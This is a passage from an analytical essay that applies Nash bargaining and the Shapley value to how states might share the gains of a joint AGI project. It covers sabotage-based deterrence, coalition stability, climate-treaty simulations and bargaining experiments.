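For a project with 38 members, the exact figure is 26%, ten times an equal share. That applies only if a single member has this power. If all 38 could block, they would be in identical positions and each would get 2.6%.

Blocking may also hurt the blocker, for instance because other members would punish it. If the blocker's own loss is a fraction c of the output it destroys, its share in a large group falls to (1 − c)²/4 of the total. If c is one half, the share falls from 25% to about 6%.

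The number of members who can block the project also matters. Kohlberg and Neyman find that two particular members get about 42% between them if the project needs approval from both, but only about 8% if either one's approval is enough. A project that could get a vital input from either of two independent suppliers would therefore be much less exposed to threats than one that needed both.

### Which numbers go into the formula

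The Shapley value rewards contributions, but like Nash bargaining it also rewards threats if the coalition values include them, as they did when Shapley proposed it. He took his definition of coalition value from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who defined it as the total that a group could secure even if all the outsiders did everything they could to reduce it. The running example instead assumes that outsiders go about their own business.

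In the two-state sabotage example, Leader can secure only 30 against a hostile Rival, while Rival can secure 5 by spending nothing on sabotage. The Shapley formula then gives Leader 62.5 and Rival 37.5, so Rival gets even more than under Nash bargaining with variable threats. The table lists Leader's share first and adds a case in which sabotage would lower Rival's payoff more than Leader's.

| Rule and assumptions | Sabotage costs Rival 5 | Sabotage costs Rival 45 |
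|---|---:|---:|
| Either rule, assuming no sabotage | 82.5 / 17.5 | 82.5 / 17.5 |
| Nash bargaining with variable threats | 65 / 35 | 82.5 / 17.5 |
| Shapley value, assuming hostile outsiders | 62.5 / 37.5 | 62.5 / 37.5 |

The bottom row leaves out the cost of sabotage because we assume that Rival attacks when we calculate Leader's value, but not when we calculate Rival's. Shapley acknowledged that values calculated this way do not distinguish threats that hurt only their target from threats that hurt both sides. Harsanyi's version corrects this by using the difference between the two sides' payoffs.

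The correction can matter even without sabotage. Kohlberg and Neyman consider two firms that plan to collude, each of which could flood the market and wipe out the other's profits. The Shapley formula, applied to hostile values, splits the monopoly profit equally. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula gives more to the firm with lower production costs, because flooding the market would cost it less.

For two states, the main question is therefore whether to count only what each could achieve in peace or also the damage it could do to the other. This choice changes Rival's share by at least 17.5 points when a state loses little by sabotaging the other.

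A group's threat to leave and work together is different from a threat to do damage. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) subtracts disagreement payoffs but treats what a group could get by leaving as a constraint on the deal. In the wide-gap example, Leader and Supplier get 86.7 from the deal but could make 90 as a pair. Requiring the deal to give them 90 would reduce Rival's share from 13.3 to 10. If the pair could make only 86, the constraint would have no effect.

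### Deterrence by sabotage

Threats of sabotage are already part of the debate about advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that saw a rival's project as a threat to its survival would try to disable it. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

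MAIM is meant to stop dangerous projects, not to win anyone a larger share, although Hendrycks and colleagues mention negotiated benefit-sharing. A threat that makes it harder to build AGI alone still changes what each state would have without a deal. Suppose Leader and Rival could each reduce the other's solo payoff to zero with almost no loss to themselves. The gap d would then be zero, and each state would get half of the joint total whether Leader's solo payoff had been 70 or 90.

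Sabotage favours the laggard because the leader has more to lose. If only Leader could sabotage, it could destroy just 5, and its share would rise from 82.5 to 85. Rival could destroy 70, so Leader's share would fall to 47.5 if only Rival had this power. If both could sabotage, the advantage of a technical lead would disappear, provided the threats worked and the states could count on them.

That proviso is hard to meet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of mutual sabotage threats may be the default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such threats would deter only if states could detect dangerous progress early enough and if stopping a project at that point would prevent it from producing smarter-than-human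 AI.

Critics also doubt that states would have time to act. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) treats fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, as the main line that a rival must not cross. David Abecassis had argued that such research might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years by most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. If Abecassis is right, a laggard's threat would have little effect on the shares once its rival's research became autonomous, so the laggard would have to bargain before then.

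Another objection is that the threat might not change anyone's behaviour. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state that halts its program to avoid an attack loses about as much as if it had been attacked. This is a serious problem if halting is the only way to avoid the attack, but less serious if the state can join a shared project instead. In the example, Leader would get nothing if it halted, 30 if it carried on and Rival sabotaged it, and 65 if it accepted the deal. A government might therefore agree to a shared project even if it would defy a demand to halt its own.

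### Would a state carry out its threat?

Nash's model assumes that states can bind themselves to their threats. In the sabotage example, Rival would have to spend 5 after the talks failed and would get nothing back, so Leader might reasonably expect it not to carry out the threat. If Leader put the chance of sabotage at only one in four, Rival's share would be about 21.9 instead of 35.

Kohlberg and Neyman deliberately count such threats. In one of their examples, ordinary competition would give the first player 1 and the second player 5, but the first player could instead leave both with nothing. In a game without side payments, this threat isn't credible because the first player would lose by carrying it out. Their theory still raises the first player's share to 3, since the second player has far more to lose. If the first player would lose an extra 1 by carrying out the threat, its share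 falls to 2.5. Their theory measures what a position is worth when the players can bargain over their threats, so its figures probably overstate what a state would get if nobody believed its threat.

A state would have more reason to carry out a threat if it expected similar disputes later. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly than in Nash's single negotiation. This may apply well to trade in chips, where a supplier that sold to everyone after a failed negotiation would struggle to get better terms the next time. It applies less well to AGI if the first state to build it could end the competition for good.

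In that case, however, sabotage could be worthwhile for its own sake. In the earlier winner-take-all race, suppose that sabotage would raise Rival's chance of winning from 5% to 30%, barring a catastrophe. Rival's solo payoff would rise from 4.5 to 27, a gain of 22.5 before the costs of the sabotage, so it would not need to commit to sabotage in advance. If sabotage cost almost nothing, the possibility of sabotage would raise Rival's share from 9.5 to 32.

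Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM in a similar way. They expect states to act because a rival with sole control of superintelligence could dominate them completely, and they think spy agencies and cyber commands would prepare for sabotage anyway. They report an objection from *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. If the state that was behind could accept coming second, it would have less reason to risk an attack, and its threat would give it less leverage in talks.

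### Retaliation and defence

Leader could also answer a threat with one of its own. Suppose that, if Rival sabotaged it, Leader would retaliate in a way that reduced Rival's payoff by 20 and its own by a further 5. Without a deal, Leader would then have 25 and Rival would have −20, so Leader's share of a deal would be 72.5 and Rival's would be 27.5. Leader would recover 7.5 of the 17.5 it lost to Rival's threat.

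One objection to MAIM has been that states might not be able to tell who was behind an attack, and so would not know whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody identifies the saboteur. That reply works for deterrence, but a state that wants a larger share has to tell the states it bargains with about its threat, so it would be an obvious suspect if an attack followed.

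In Nash's model, the parties always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat. Real talks sometimes fail, and threats make failure worse. If the talks in the main sabotage example had a 20% chance of failing, the expected total would be 95 without the threat and 86 with it. Rival would still want to make the threat, because it would raise Rival's expected payoff from 15 to 28 while cutting Leader's from 80 to 58. The expected total could fall much further if an attack led to war, or if poor intelligence led a state to attack a project that wasn't close to success, as Rehman and colleagues fear.

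Leader's other option is defence. If it could limit the damage from sabotage to 10, its share would rise from 65 to 80. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes could stop them, which would be dangerously unstable. A missile strike on a nuclear power could harm the attacker far more than the target. The strike would then be useless as a variable threat, but a state that feared for its survival might still launch it.

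For this reason, MAIM's supporters want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. Researchers at RAND take a different approach. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict its rivals' progress. If such measures also kept coming second from being a disaster, a laggard would have less reason to attack.

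### Refusing to supply

Some threats are only refusals to trade, and whether these count as damage depends on what we assume would happen without a deal. If we assume Leader could keep buying machines on ordinary terms, its solo payoff is 70, and a threat to halt those sales could reduce that payoff to 40. If we assume there would be no sales, its solo payoff is 40, and the machines are part of what Supplier contributes to a deal. Supplier could therefore describe the same refusal as withholding a contribution, while Leader could describe it as coercion.

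An embargo also takes time to work, since installed chips keep running. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. The threat of an embargo would be strong in a race expected to last three years but weak if AGI were six months away. Imposing an embargo also encourages the target to find substitutes. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes American export controls on AI as less and less effective. A supplier may therefore gain more from threatening an embargo than from one its customer has had years to work around.

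### Does paying for restraint invite more threats?

If Rival receives 17.5 extra because it can sabotage Leader, other states have a reason to acquire the same ability. Leader would also have to keep giving Rival extra, because Rival could still carry out its threat after the first transfer. Rehman and colleagues call MAIM's threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and a rule that rewarded such threats might lead to more of them.

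Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge of coercion. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others, and that the threat of sabotage is self-defence. The formula gives the same shares on either view, so it can't be used to distinguish blackmail from compensation for a real danger. States would have to decide which of the two they were dealing with before they agreed on what the formula should count.

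Leader and Rival could agree to calculate the shares as though nobody would attack. This agreement could hold in the main sabotage example, where Rival would get 17.5 by signing and nothing by carrying out its threat. Leader could refuse to offer more and still expect Rival to sign. The agreement would be harder to sustain in the race, where Rival would get 9.5 if threats weren't counted, but could expect 27 from sabotage, less the costs of carrying it out. If those costs were less than 17.5, Rival would reject the deal, and Leader would have to offer more whether or not it thought Rival deserved it.

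Penalties could reduce the need to pay a potential saboteur. Kohlberg and Neyman suggest using their measure to design penalties that deter officials from taking bribes, since it estimates what an official could gain from the power to refuse approval. The other members of a joint project could likewise agree to jointly punish a saboteur. In the main sabotage example, an expected penalty of 35 would make Rival's threat worthless.

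The form of the payment also affects whether Rival has reason to threaten sabotage again. If Rival received 35 in cash at the start, it would lose nothing by repeating the threat the next year. If it received a 35% stake in the project instead, damage of 40 would cost it 14, on top of the 5 it would spend on the sabotage. The members could also agree that a saboteur would forfeit its stake.

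## Which rule would a leader accept, and which would a laggard?

A government that receives an offer from a joint AGI project can instead go alone, leave with just one partner, argue for the other rule, or wait until its position improves. A division will last only if none of these alternatives looks better, so each one is a test. The table applies the four tests to the two running examples, ignoring sabotage. Leader's solo payoff is 30 when the gap is narrow and 70 when it is wide.

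| | Nash, narrow gap | Shapley, narrow gap | Nash, wide gap | Shapley, wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does each state get more than it would alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does each pair get at least what it could make by leaving? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which states would get more under the other rule? | Leader | Rival, Supplier | Leader, Supplier | Rival |
| Would Leader stay if its solo payoff then rose by 20? | No | No | No | No |

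Of a state's alternatives to the joint project, going alone is the easiest to improve on. If the project produces any surplus, Nash bargaining gives every state more than it would get alone, and in these examples so does the Shapley value.

Leaving in pairs is a bigger problem. When the gap is wide, Leader and Supplier could make 90 without Rival, which is 3.3 more than Nash bargaining gives them together. Each could gain 1.7 by leaving, and Rival's share would fall from 13.3 to 5. The Shapley value gives them 91.7, so they would stay. Rival prefers Nash bargaining here but can't count on getting its Nash share.

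If the deal had to give the pair as much as they could make without Rival, Leader would get 80 and the other two 10 each. Rival would get only what it adds to the pair, and the pair would split their own surplus of 20 equally. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) derives this requirement from axioms much like Nash's.

Vohra and Ray also consider a weaker threat, in which a pair that leaves must divide its gains by the Nash rule too. Leader would then get 80 from the two-state deal and Supplier 10. They will leave together only if both gain, so the project has to match that deal for only one of them. It could pay Leader 80, Rival 12.5 and Supplier 7.5, or Leader 77.5, Rival 12.5 and Supplier 10. Rival would probably get less than 12.5, though, because Leader and Supplier could agree on a different split before leaving. If the project offered them 80 and 7.5, for example,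 they could leave and take 81.5 and 8.5.

When AGI needs 75% of the three states' compute, the Shapley value fails the same test, and so does the ordinary Nash division. The weaker kind of threat gives Leader 50 and the others 25 each, so Leader gets more than its Nash share of 33.3 but less than its Shapley share of 66.7.

Supplier is the only state whose preferred rule changes as the gap widens, so it would decide a vote among the three states on the rule. It would side with Rival while the gap was narrow and with Leader once the gap had widened.

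### When a leader would prefer Nash bargaining

The leader prefers the Shapley value in these examples because the pairs that include it produce more surplus, on average, than the two followers produce as a pair. It would prefer Nash bargaining if the followers' pair produced more than that average.

In the narrow-gap example, Leader gets more under Nash bargaining than under the Shapley value once Rival and Supplier can make more than 40 together. If they could make 50 instead of 35, Leader would get 43.3 under the Shapley value and still 46.7 under Nash bargaining.

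Export controls could produce this pattern. Suppose that Leader already buys Supplier's machines on ordinary terms, so its solo payoff includes their benefit, and has persuaded Supplier not to sell to Rival. A new deal between Leader and Supplier would add little, but one between Rival and Supplier would end the embargo and might add a lot. With the solo payoffs of the wide-gap example, let the pair surplus be 15 for Rival and Supplier and 5 for each of the other two pairs. The Shapley value gives Leader 75, Rival 15 and Supplier 10, while Nash bargaining gives them 78.3, 13.3 and 8.3. Leader would argue for an equal split of the surplus, and Rival and Supplier would want it divided by contribution.

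### Would the laggards gain by forming a bloc?

Rival and Supplier might try to improve their position by negotiating as one party. With only two parties, the two rules would give the same split. When the gap is narrow, the bloc could make 35 by itself and Leader could make 30, which leaves a surplus of 35. The bloc would get half of that surplus, for a total of 52.5.

| How Rival and Supplier bargain | Their total, narrow gap | Their total, wide gap |
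|---|---:|---:|
| Separately, under Nash bargaining | 53.3 | 21.7 |
| Separately, under the Shapley value | 51.7 | 19.2 |
| As one party | 52.5 | 20 |
| As one party that keeps two seats | 58.3 | 23.3 |

In these examples, forming a bloc helps the followers if the alternative is the Shapley value and hurts them if it is Nash bargaining. Both results depend on the numbers. Under Nash bargaining, two separate followers receive two-thirds of the full surplus. A bloc keeps all of its pair surplus but only half of the rest, so the followers gain from forming one only if the pair surplus is more than a third of the full surplus. When the gap is narrow, the pair surplus is 15 and a third of the full surplus is 16.7, so the followers do slightly worse as a bloc.

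Under the Shapley value, the followers gain by forming a bloc only if the three pair surpluses add up to more than the full surplus. The sum is 5 higher in both examples. But if a breakthrough made the narrow-gap project worth 120 and changed nothing else, the followers would get 65 separately and only 62.5 as a bloc. Roughly, a bloc helps the followers when Leader could use one in place of the other, because it stops Leader from playing them off against each other. It hurts them when Leader needs both, because two states that can each block the project have more power than one.

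The game theorist John Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that parties can weaken themselves by joining forces. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, explores one explanation, that members who merge exchange several rights to make proposals for a single one. In his example, two players can each make 1 alone. Bargaining as one unit helps them if they can make 2.5 together, but hurts them if private information, which neither can be relied on to report honestly, limits them to 2. Rival and Supplier might well be in the second position, because governments tend to hide what their AI programs can do.

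Vidal-Puga then changes the procedure so that a bloc's chance of making the proposal is proportional to its number of members. In the three-state case, the bloc receives two-thirds of the surplus between it and Leader instead of half. The bottom row of the table shows the resulting totals, which are higher than the followers would get separately under either rule. How many seats a bloc keeps can therefore matter more than whether it forms. Followers should want to take joint positions but keep separate seats, and a leader should want the opposite.

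A bloc also has to divide its share of the gains among its members. The usual extension of the Shapley value to blocs, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, counts only the orders in which the bloc's members join one directly after the other. When the gap is wide, it gives Rival 8.75 and Supplier 11.25, each 0.4 more than under the ordinary Shapley value. Compared with Nash bargaining among three separate states, however, Supplier gains 2.9 and Rival loses 4.6, so Rival would refuse to join the bloc unless Supplier compensated it.

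Real bargainers may not follow either calculation. In the experiment in *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could bargain with a third either separately or as a joint venture. They often formed a joint venture, although in theory only one of them had an interest in doing so. Joint ventures had no significant effect on the two players' payoffs, but the third player got less.

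### Bargaining over the rule itself

States that disagree about how to divide the gains might try to agree on a rule first. But they could easily calculate what each rule would give them, so they may end up arguing about the rule instead. Some game theorists argue that one rule would still prevail.

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), van Damme considers two parties who each choose a rule for dividing the gains. If the rules give different outcomes, neither party can receive more than its own rule gave it. The parties then reapply their rules to the remaining deals, and repeat this process until the outcomes converge. Of the rules van Damme allows, only Nash's is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem.

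The earlier example in which Leader's parliament bans any deal that gives Rival more than 50 shows why. Leader names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which is based on the most each party could get, and asks for 66.7. Rival names Nash's rule and asks for 50. In the next round, the most Leader can get is 66.7 instead of 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it only 57.1. Later rounds give it 53.3, then 51.6, and so on towards 50. Nash's rule gives Leader 50 in every round because of the independence axiom.

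Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's procedure can waste some of the gains, and proposed a modified version that reaches the same conclusions without the waste. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, extended the result to any number of players and let them name any bargaining solution.

This doesn't settle the choice between Nash bargaining and the Shapley value. A bargaining solution in Trockel's sense uses only the possible deals and the disagreement payoffs, so every rule in the contest ignores what pairs could achieve. The dispute is over whether the division should take that into account.

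The power to leave would probably have more influence. When the gap is wide, Rival gains 8.3 over its solo payoff under Nash bargaining but only 3.3 under the Shapley value. If a breakdown would leave every state on its own, Rival should accept up to a 60% risk of one to get Nash bargaining, while Leader and Supplier should each accept no more than a 23% risk to get the Shapley value. That suggests Rival would hold out longer. But if talks broke down, Leader and Supplier could sign a deal without Rival that gave them 80 and 10. Since that is more than their Nash shares and almost as much as their Shapley shares, they would risk very little by refusing Nash bargaining.

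If the parties agreed on Nash bargaining, they would also have to agree on the bargaining weights. *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory* (Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix, 2008) compares four sets of weights for a climate agreement among 12 world regions. If all 12 cooperated, India would get 37% of the surplus with weights based on ability to pay and 1.4% with weights based on GDP. The United States would get 0.5% with the first set and 27% with the second. Both are weighted versions of Nash bargaining, so a leader offered a large enough weight could easily prefer Nash bargaining to the Shapley value.

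### Before anyone knows who will lead

The states might agree on a rule more easily before they know which position each will occupy. If each state had an equal chance of becoming Leader, Rival or Supplier, its expected share would be 33.3 under either rule, because both rules divide the whole 100 among the three positions. A state that cared only about its expected share would have no reason to prefer either rule.

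Cautious states would lean towards the rule with the more equal shares. Suppose that each state's utility is the square root of its gains. In the wide-gap example, a state with an equal chance of being in each position would value that prospect as much as a guaranteed 26.3 under Nash bargaining and 25.6 under the Shapley value. When the gap is narrow, the difference is only 0.2.

One can also argue that the Shapley value is the natural measure at this stage. Hart, in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes it as a player's estimate, before play begins, of what it will receive. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, made this precise by proving that the Shapley value measures how much a player values its position in a game if, and only if, the player is neutral to two kinds of risk. One is the ordinary risk of a lottery. The other, which he calls strategic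 risk, comes from not knowing how a bargain with other people will turn out. For example, suppose four states must all agree on how to divide 100. A state that is neutral to strategic risk would value its place among the four at exactly 25. A small state that expected the others to outmanoeuvre it would value its place at less.

In *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (1978), Roth applied the same approach to bargaining without side payments, where the value of a position again depends on the player's attitude to strategic risk. A state can use his results to help work out what a seat at the talks is worth to it, but they don't show that the other states ought to give it that much.

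The states would have some idea of their future positions. The United States and China can't be sure which of them will be ahead in five years, but a country that makes chips and has no AGI program can be fairly sure that it will be a supplier. If the two front-runners have equal chances of leading, and a narrow gap and a wide gap are equally likely, each front-runner can expect 43.8 under Nash bargaining and 43.3 under the Shapley value, while the supplier can expect 12.5 and 13.3. The front-runners and the supplier would therefore disagree over the rule even if they negotiated early, though the stakes would be small.

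### Signing early and leaving later

The timing of the agreement matters much more to the states than the choice of rule. If the gap widens as in the two examples, Leader's share rises by 31.7 under Nash bargaining and 32.5 under the Shapley value, while the choice of rule changes it by at most 2.5. Rival loses 23.3 under Nash bargaining and 27.5 under the Shapley value, and Supplier loses 8.3 and 5. Laggards should therefore want to sign early, and a leader that expects to pull further ahead should want to sign late.

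Even a small chance of pulling ahead could justify the delay. Suppose a year's wait reduces all the gains by 5%, and Leader either reaches the wide-gap case or stays where it is. Under Nash bargaining, Leader does better by waiting if the chance of improvement is more than about 8%. If its lead is as likely to shrink as to grow, it has much less reason to wait.

Even if a laggard persuades the leader to sign early, the leader may not keep to the treaty. Suppose the treaty promises Leader its narrow-gap Shapley share of 48.3, and a few years later Leader's own program is worth 70. Leader can leave, or threaten to leave unless its partners pay it more. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) analyses the general case. A state that is weak now can promise its opponent generous treatment later, but it may want to break the promise once it is strong, and it certainly will if the shift in power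 is large and rapid enough. The opponent can foresee this, so it uses its power while it still has some.

In the AGI case, Rival is the temporarily strong state. It may already be behind, but its position is better now than it will be once the gap has widened. Suppose Rival could secure 30 by acting now, for instance by sabotaging Leader's program and racing on. Leader promises it 35.8 if it holds back. But once the gap is wide, Leader and Supplier can make 90 without Rival, so Rival can't expect to keep more than 10. Leader could also pay some of the money in advance, but if it can spare only 10 before AGI earns anything, Rival can expect at most 20 in total and does better to act. An advance payment of more than 20 would make holding back the better choice. So would an enforceable promise, which might leave both states better off.

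Another solution is to prevent the shift. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues that shifts in power never lead to war in a model where states have full information and can negotiate over the sources of their power. States have sometimes done this by creating demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programs. Leader could put some of its data centres under joint control. To keep the narrow-gap Shapley division stable, joint control would have to keep Leader's solo payoff below 48.3 and the value of a deal between Leader and Supplier below 64.2. Data centres are large enough to count and inspect. If Leader's advantage came from a better training method, that method would be much harder to hand over, and Rival might not know it existed.

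The states could also penalize leaving. If Leader gets 48.3 inside the project and could get 70 outside, a penalty of 21.7 would be enough to keep it from going alone. Leader and Supplier together get 64.2 inside and could get 90 outside, so their penalties would have to total at least 25.8. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, model climate coalitions that countries join and leave one at a time, and find that a cost of leaving can make a larger coalition stable. They note that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States from the Paris Agreement. A penalty works only if the remaining members can collect it, which may be difficult if the most powerful state leaves.

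The third possibility is to let the shares change with the solo payoffs. A treaty could recalculate each state's share every year, so that Leader would get its wide-gap share once it pulled ahead. Leader would then have little reason to delay signing. Rival would lose the protection that made signing early attractive, though it would still benefit from a safer project in the meantime.

### Who signs first

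Some of the states might sign an agreement before the others join. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, the members of a new agreement divide the surplus it adds over the situation at signing, which includes any smaller agreements already in force. The table applies this method to the wide-gap example, with equal bargaining weights.

| First to sign | Leader | Rival | Supplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
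| All three together | 78.3 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Leader and Supplier | 81.7 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Leader and Rival | 79.2 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| Rival and Supplier | 76.7 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

If Leader and Supplier sign first, they split their pair surplus of 20, which leaves Leader with 80 and Supplier with 10. Bringing in Rival then raises the total for all three from 95 to 100, and each state gets a third of the increase. Rival ends up with 6.7, less than under either the Shapley value or an ordinary Nash deal among all three.

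If two of the three sign first, each gets more than it would if all three signed at once, and the difference is a sixth of the pair's surplus. That is 3.3 each for Leader and Supplier but only 0.8 each for the members of either other pair, so Leader and Supplier have the strongest reason to sign early. Rival's best defence would be to sign with one of them before they signed with each other.

In the model, an agreement needs every member's consent to form, but any member can end it. A full agreement, which includes every state, lasts once it forms, because leaving would only return the states to arrangements they had already chosen to improve on. With three states, the full agreement eventually forms, except in some cases involving ties. With four or more, it is an open question whether the states might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever.

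These results are less reassuring about AGI than they seem, because the payoffs in the model never change. An agreement that would last at today's payoffs could still collapse when Leader's program improved. In the model, agreement may also be delayed if whoever currently benefits most from a smaller arrangement vetoes a full agreement that would use today's situation as its baseline. Patient players lose little by holding out, which can make the delay worse.

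### The rules in a climate simulation

In *Environmental Coalitions with Heterogeneous Countries*, Botteon and Carraro (1997) used a model of climate negotiations to test which coalitions would hold under each rule. They divided much of the world into five regions: Japan; the United States and Canada; the European Union; Eastern Europe and Russia; and India and China. They used earlier estimates of each region's costs of cutting emissions and its damage from climate change. The regions first decided whether to join a single agreement, then chose their emissions. A coalition counted as stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others stayed, and no outsider would gain by joining.

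In the main simulation, three coalitions were stable under Nash bargaining. All three included India and China, along with either the United States and Canada, the European Union, or both Japan and the Eastern Europe and Russia region. Under the Shapley value, the only stable coalition consisted of the United States and Canada, Eastern Europe and Russia, and India and China. All five regions had lower costs with this coalition than with any of the three Nash coalitions, and total emissions were 7 to 9% lower.

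The Shapley value also made it easier to add members. The members of its stable coalition could pay all the remaining regions enough to join, and the larger agreement would hold. Under Nash bargaining, this worked only if at least one region bound itself to cooperate.

These results favour the Shapley value, but its advantage may come partly from larger total gains instead of a better division. Under Nash bargaining, the members in the simulation chose their emissions to maximise the product of their gains, which need not produce the largest total. In the AGI examples, the total is the same under both rules.

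Stability also depended heavily on how outsiders responded. When some regions cut their emissions, others may emit more, partly because energy becomes cheaper. Botteon and Carraro increased this effect for Japan from 1% to 5%, and a coalition of four regions became stable under each rule. When they also increased it for the European Union from 7% to 15%, all five regions cooperated under both rules, because a region would now lose too much by leaving a large coalition.

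### Free-riding and racing

A country outside a climate agreement still benefits when the members cut their emissions. Vohra and Ray give an example with three countries in which this makes full cooperation impossible. If one country leaves, it correctly expects the other two to stay together and keep reducing pollution. The amounts that each country could get by leaving add up to more than full cooperation is worth. The shortfall is less than 1%, but no division, including Shapley and Nash, can satisfy all three countries.

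In their example of a research race, by contrast, three identical firms compete for a prize, and firms that join forces do research much more effectively. No firm wants to leave the group by itself, because the other two would stay together and probably beat it. But if pooling research helps enough, two firms that leave together can expect more than two-thirds of the prize. The full group can prevent this by giving two members more than a third each and the other less, even though all three contribute the same.

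The commercial and military gains from AGI look more like the race. A state outside the project might lose customers and influence to it. Safety is closer to the climate case, because a state that stayed out would still benefit if the project made a catastrophe less likely. Outsiders might also copy the project's models or use versions it released. The climate simulation is therefore a better guide to sharing the costs of AI safety than to sharing the profits of AGI.

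Membership works differently too. Botteon and Carraro let any region join, which makes sense for a climate agreement because every extra member reduces emissions. The members of an AGI project could refuse to admit a state they didn't trust or need. Finus and colleagues point out that every coalition that is stable under open membership is also stable when the members can vote to keep newcomers out, but the reverse need not be true.

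A project can pay a member only so much to stop it free-riding before the others would do better without it. Colmer (2011), in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, finds that the Shapley value and Nash bargaining both work badly when outsiders benefit from an agreement. He recommends giving each member what it would get by leaving while the others carried on, plus a share of the remainder. Suppose that in the wide-gap example Rival could get 9 outside the project, instead of 5, by copying the others' models. Its Shapley share of 8.3 would no longer be enough to keep it in. If the remainder were split equally, Colmer's method would give Leader 77, Rival 16 and Supplier 7. Rival would stay, but Leader and Supplier would together get 84, less than the 90 they could make by excluding it. The division of 80, 10 and 10 would avoid both problems, because Rival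 would get more than the 9 it could make by leaving, and Leader and Supplier would get the 90 they could make without it.

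## Which rule do people and governments follow when they divide gains?

The comparisons so far have assumed that each party works out what it could get elsewhere and insists on at least that much. In experiments with real money, people only partly do this, and many accept equal shares even when they could do better by refusing. Evidence about governments is thinner, because nobody can observe what they would have received without a deal.

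### Three students and a chat window

Lu and Stancsics ran an experiment in Zurich in 2024 that resembles the three-state example. They put 144 students into new groups of three for each of five rounds and gave each group five minutes to divide up to 100 points, worth 12 Swiss francs, by typing in a public chat. In three of the four versions, one strong player was indispensable. That player could make 100 points with both of the others, or 10, 30 or 90 with just one of them, depending on the version. Nobody could make anything alone. Students who had done better at an earlier computer task were more likely to get the strong role, so they could feel that they had partly earned it.

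Each player earns nothing alone, so the whole 100 is surplus and Nash bargaining gives each player a third, regardless of how much a pair can make. Lu and Stancsics call this division the equal split and don't test it as Nash bargaining, but the two are the same in this game. The strong player's Shapley share, by contrast, rises with the amount a pair can make.

| Version | Whose share | Nash | Shapley | Average result |
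|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A pair makes 10 | Strong player | 33.3 | 36.7 | 34.2 |
| A pair makes 30 | Strong player | 33.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |
| A pair makes 90 | Strong player | 33.3 | 63.3 | 40.7 |
| One member adds nothing | That member | 33.3 | 0 | about 20 |

When a pair could make only 10 or 30, the strong player got barely more than a third. Some of the excess came from rounding, because 100 points don't divide evenly by three and most groups gave the strong player the extra point. When a pair could make 90, the strong player's average share was only a quarter of the way from the Nash share to the Shapley share.

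In the fourth version, two players could make 100 together, and the third added nothing to any group. The third player still received something in 48 of 60 rounds.

Equal splits were the most common outcome in every version. The average of 40.7 combines two kinds of agreement. When all three players signed, the strong player never got more than 50. Strong players who got more had left out one of the weak players, often in the last seconds, after the two had competed for a place in the deal. Some strong players proposed keeping a large share while including everyone, but no group accepted.

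Leaving someone out wasted 10 points. Both rules divide the value of the full project, so neither predicts this waste. A laggard that holds out for an equal share runs a similar risk, because the others may sign without it.

The equal splits were also outside the core, meaning that some group could have done better by leaving. Any two players received 67 together, but a pair that included the strong player could make 90 on its own. In a survey afterwards, most students agreed that no group should be able to do better by leaving, though almost every agreement in that version violated this principle.

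### A monopolist who did better

Murnighan and Roth (1977), in *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, used a similar game and got results much closer to the Shapley value. One player, the monopolist, needed only one of two weaker players, and adding the other produced nothing extra. This is the same game as the AGI example with a 75% compute threshold, so the Shapley value gives the monopolist 66.7% and Nash bargaining gives it 33.3%.

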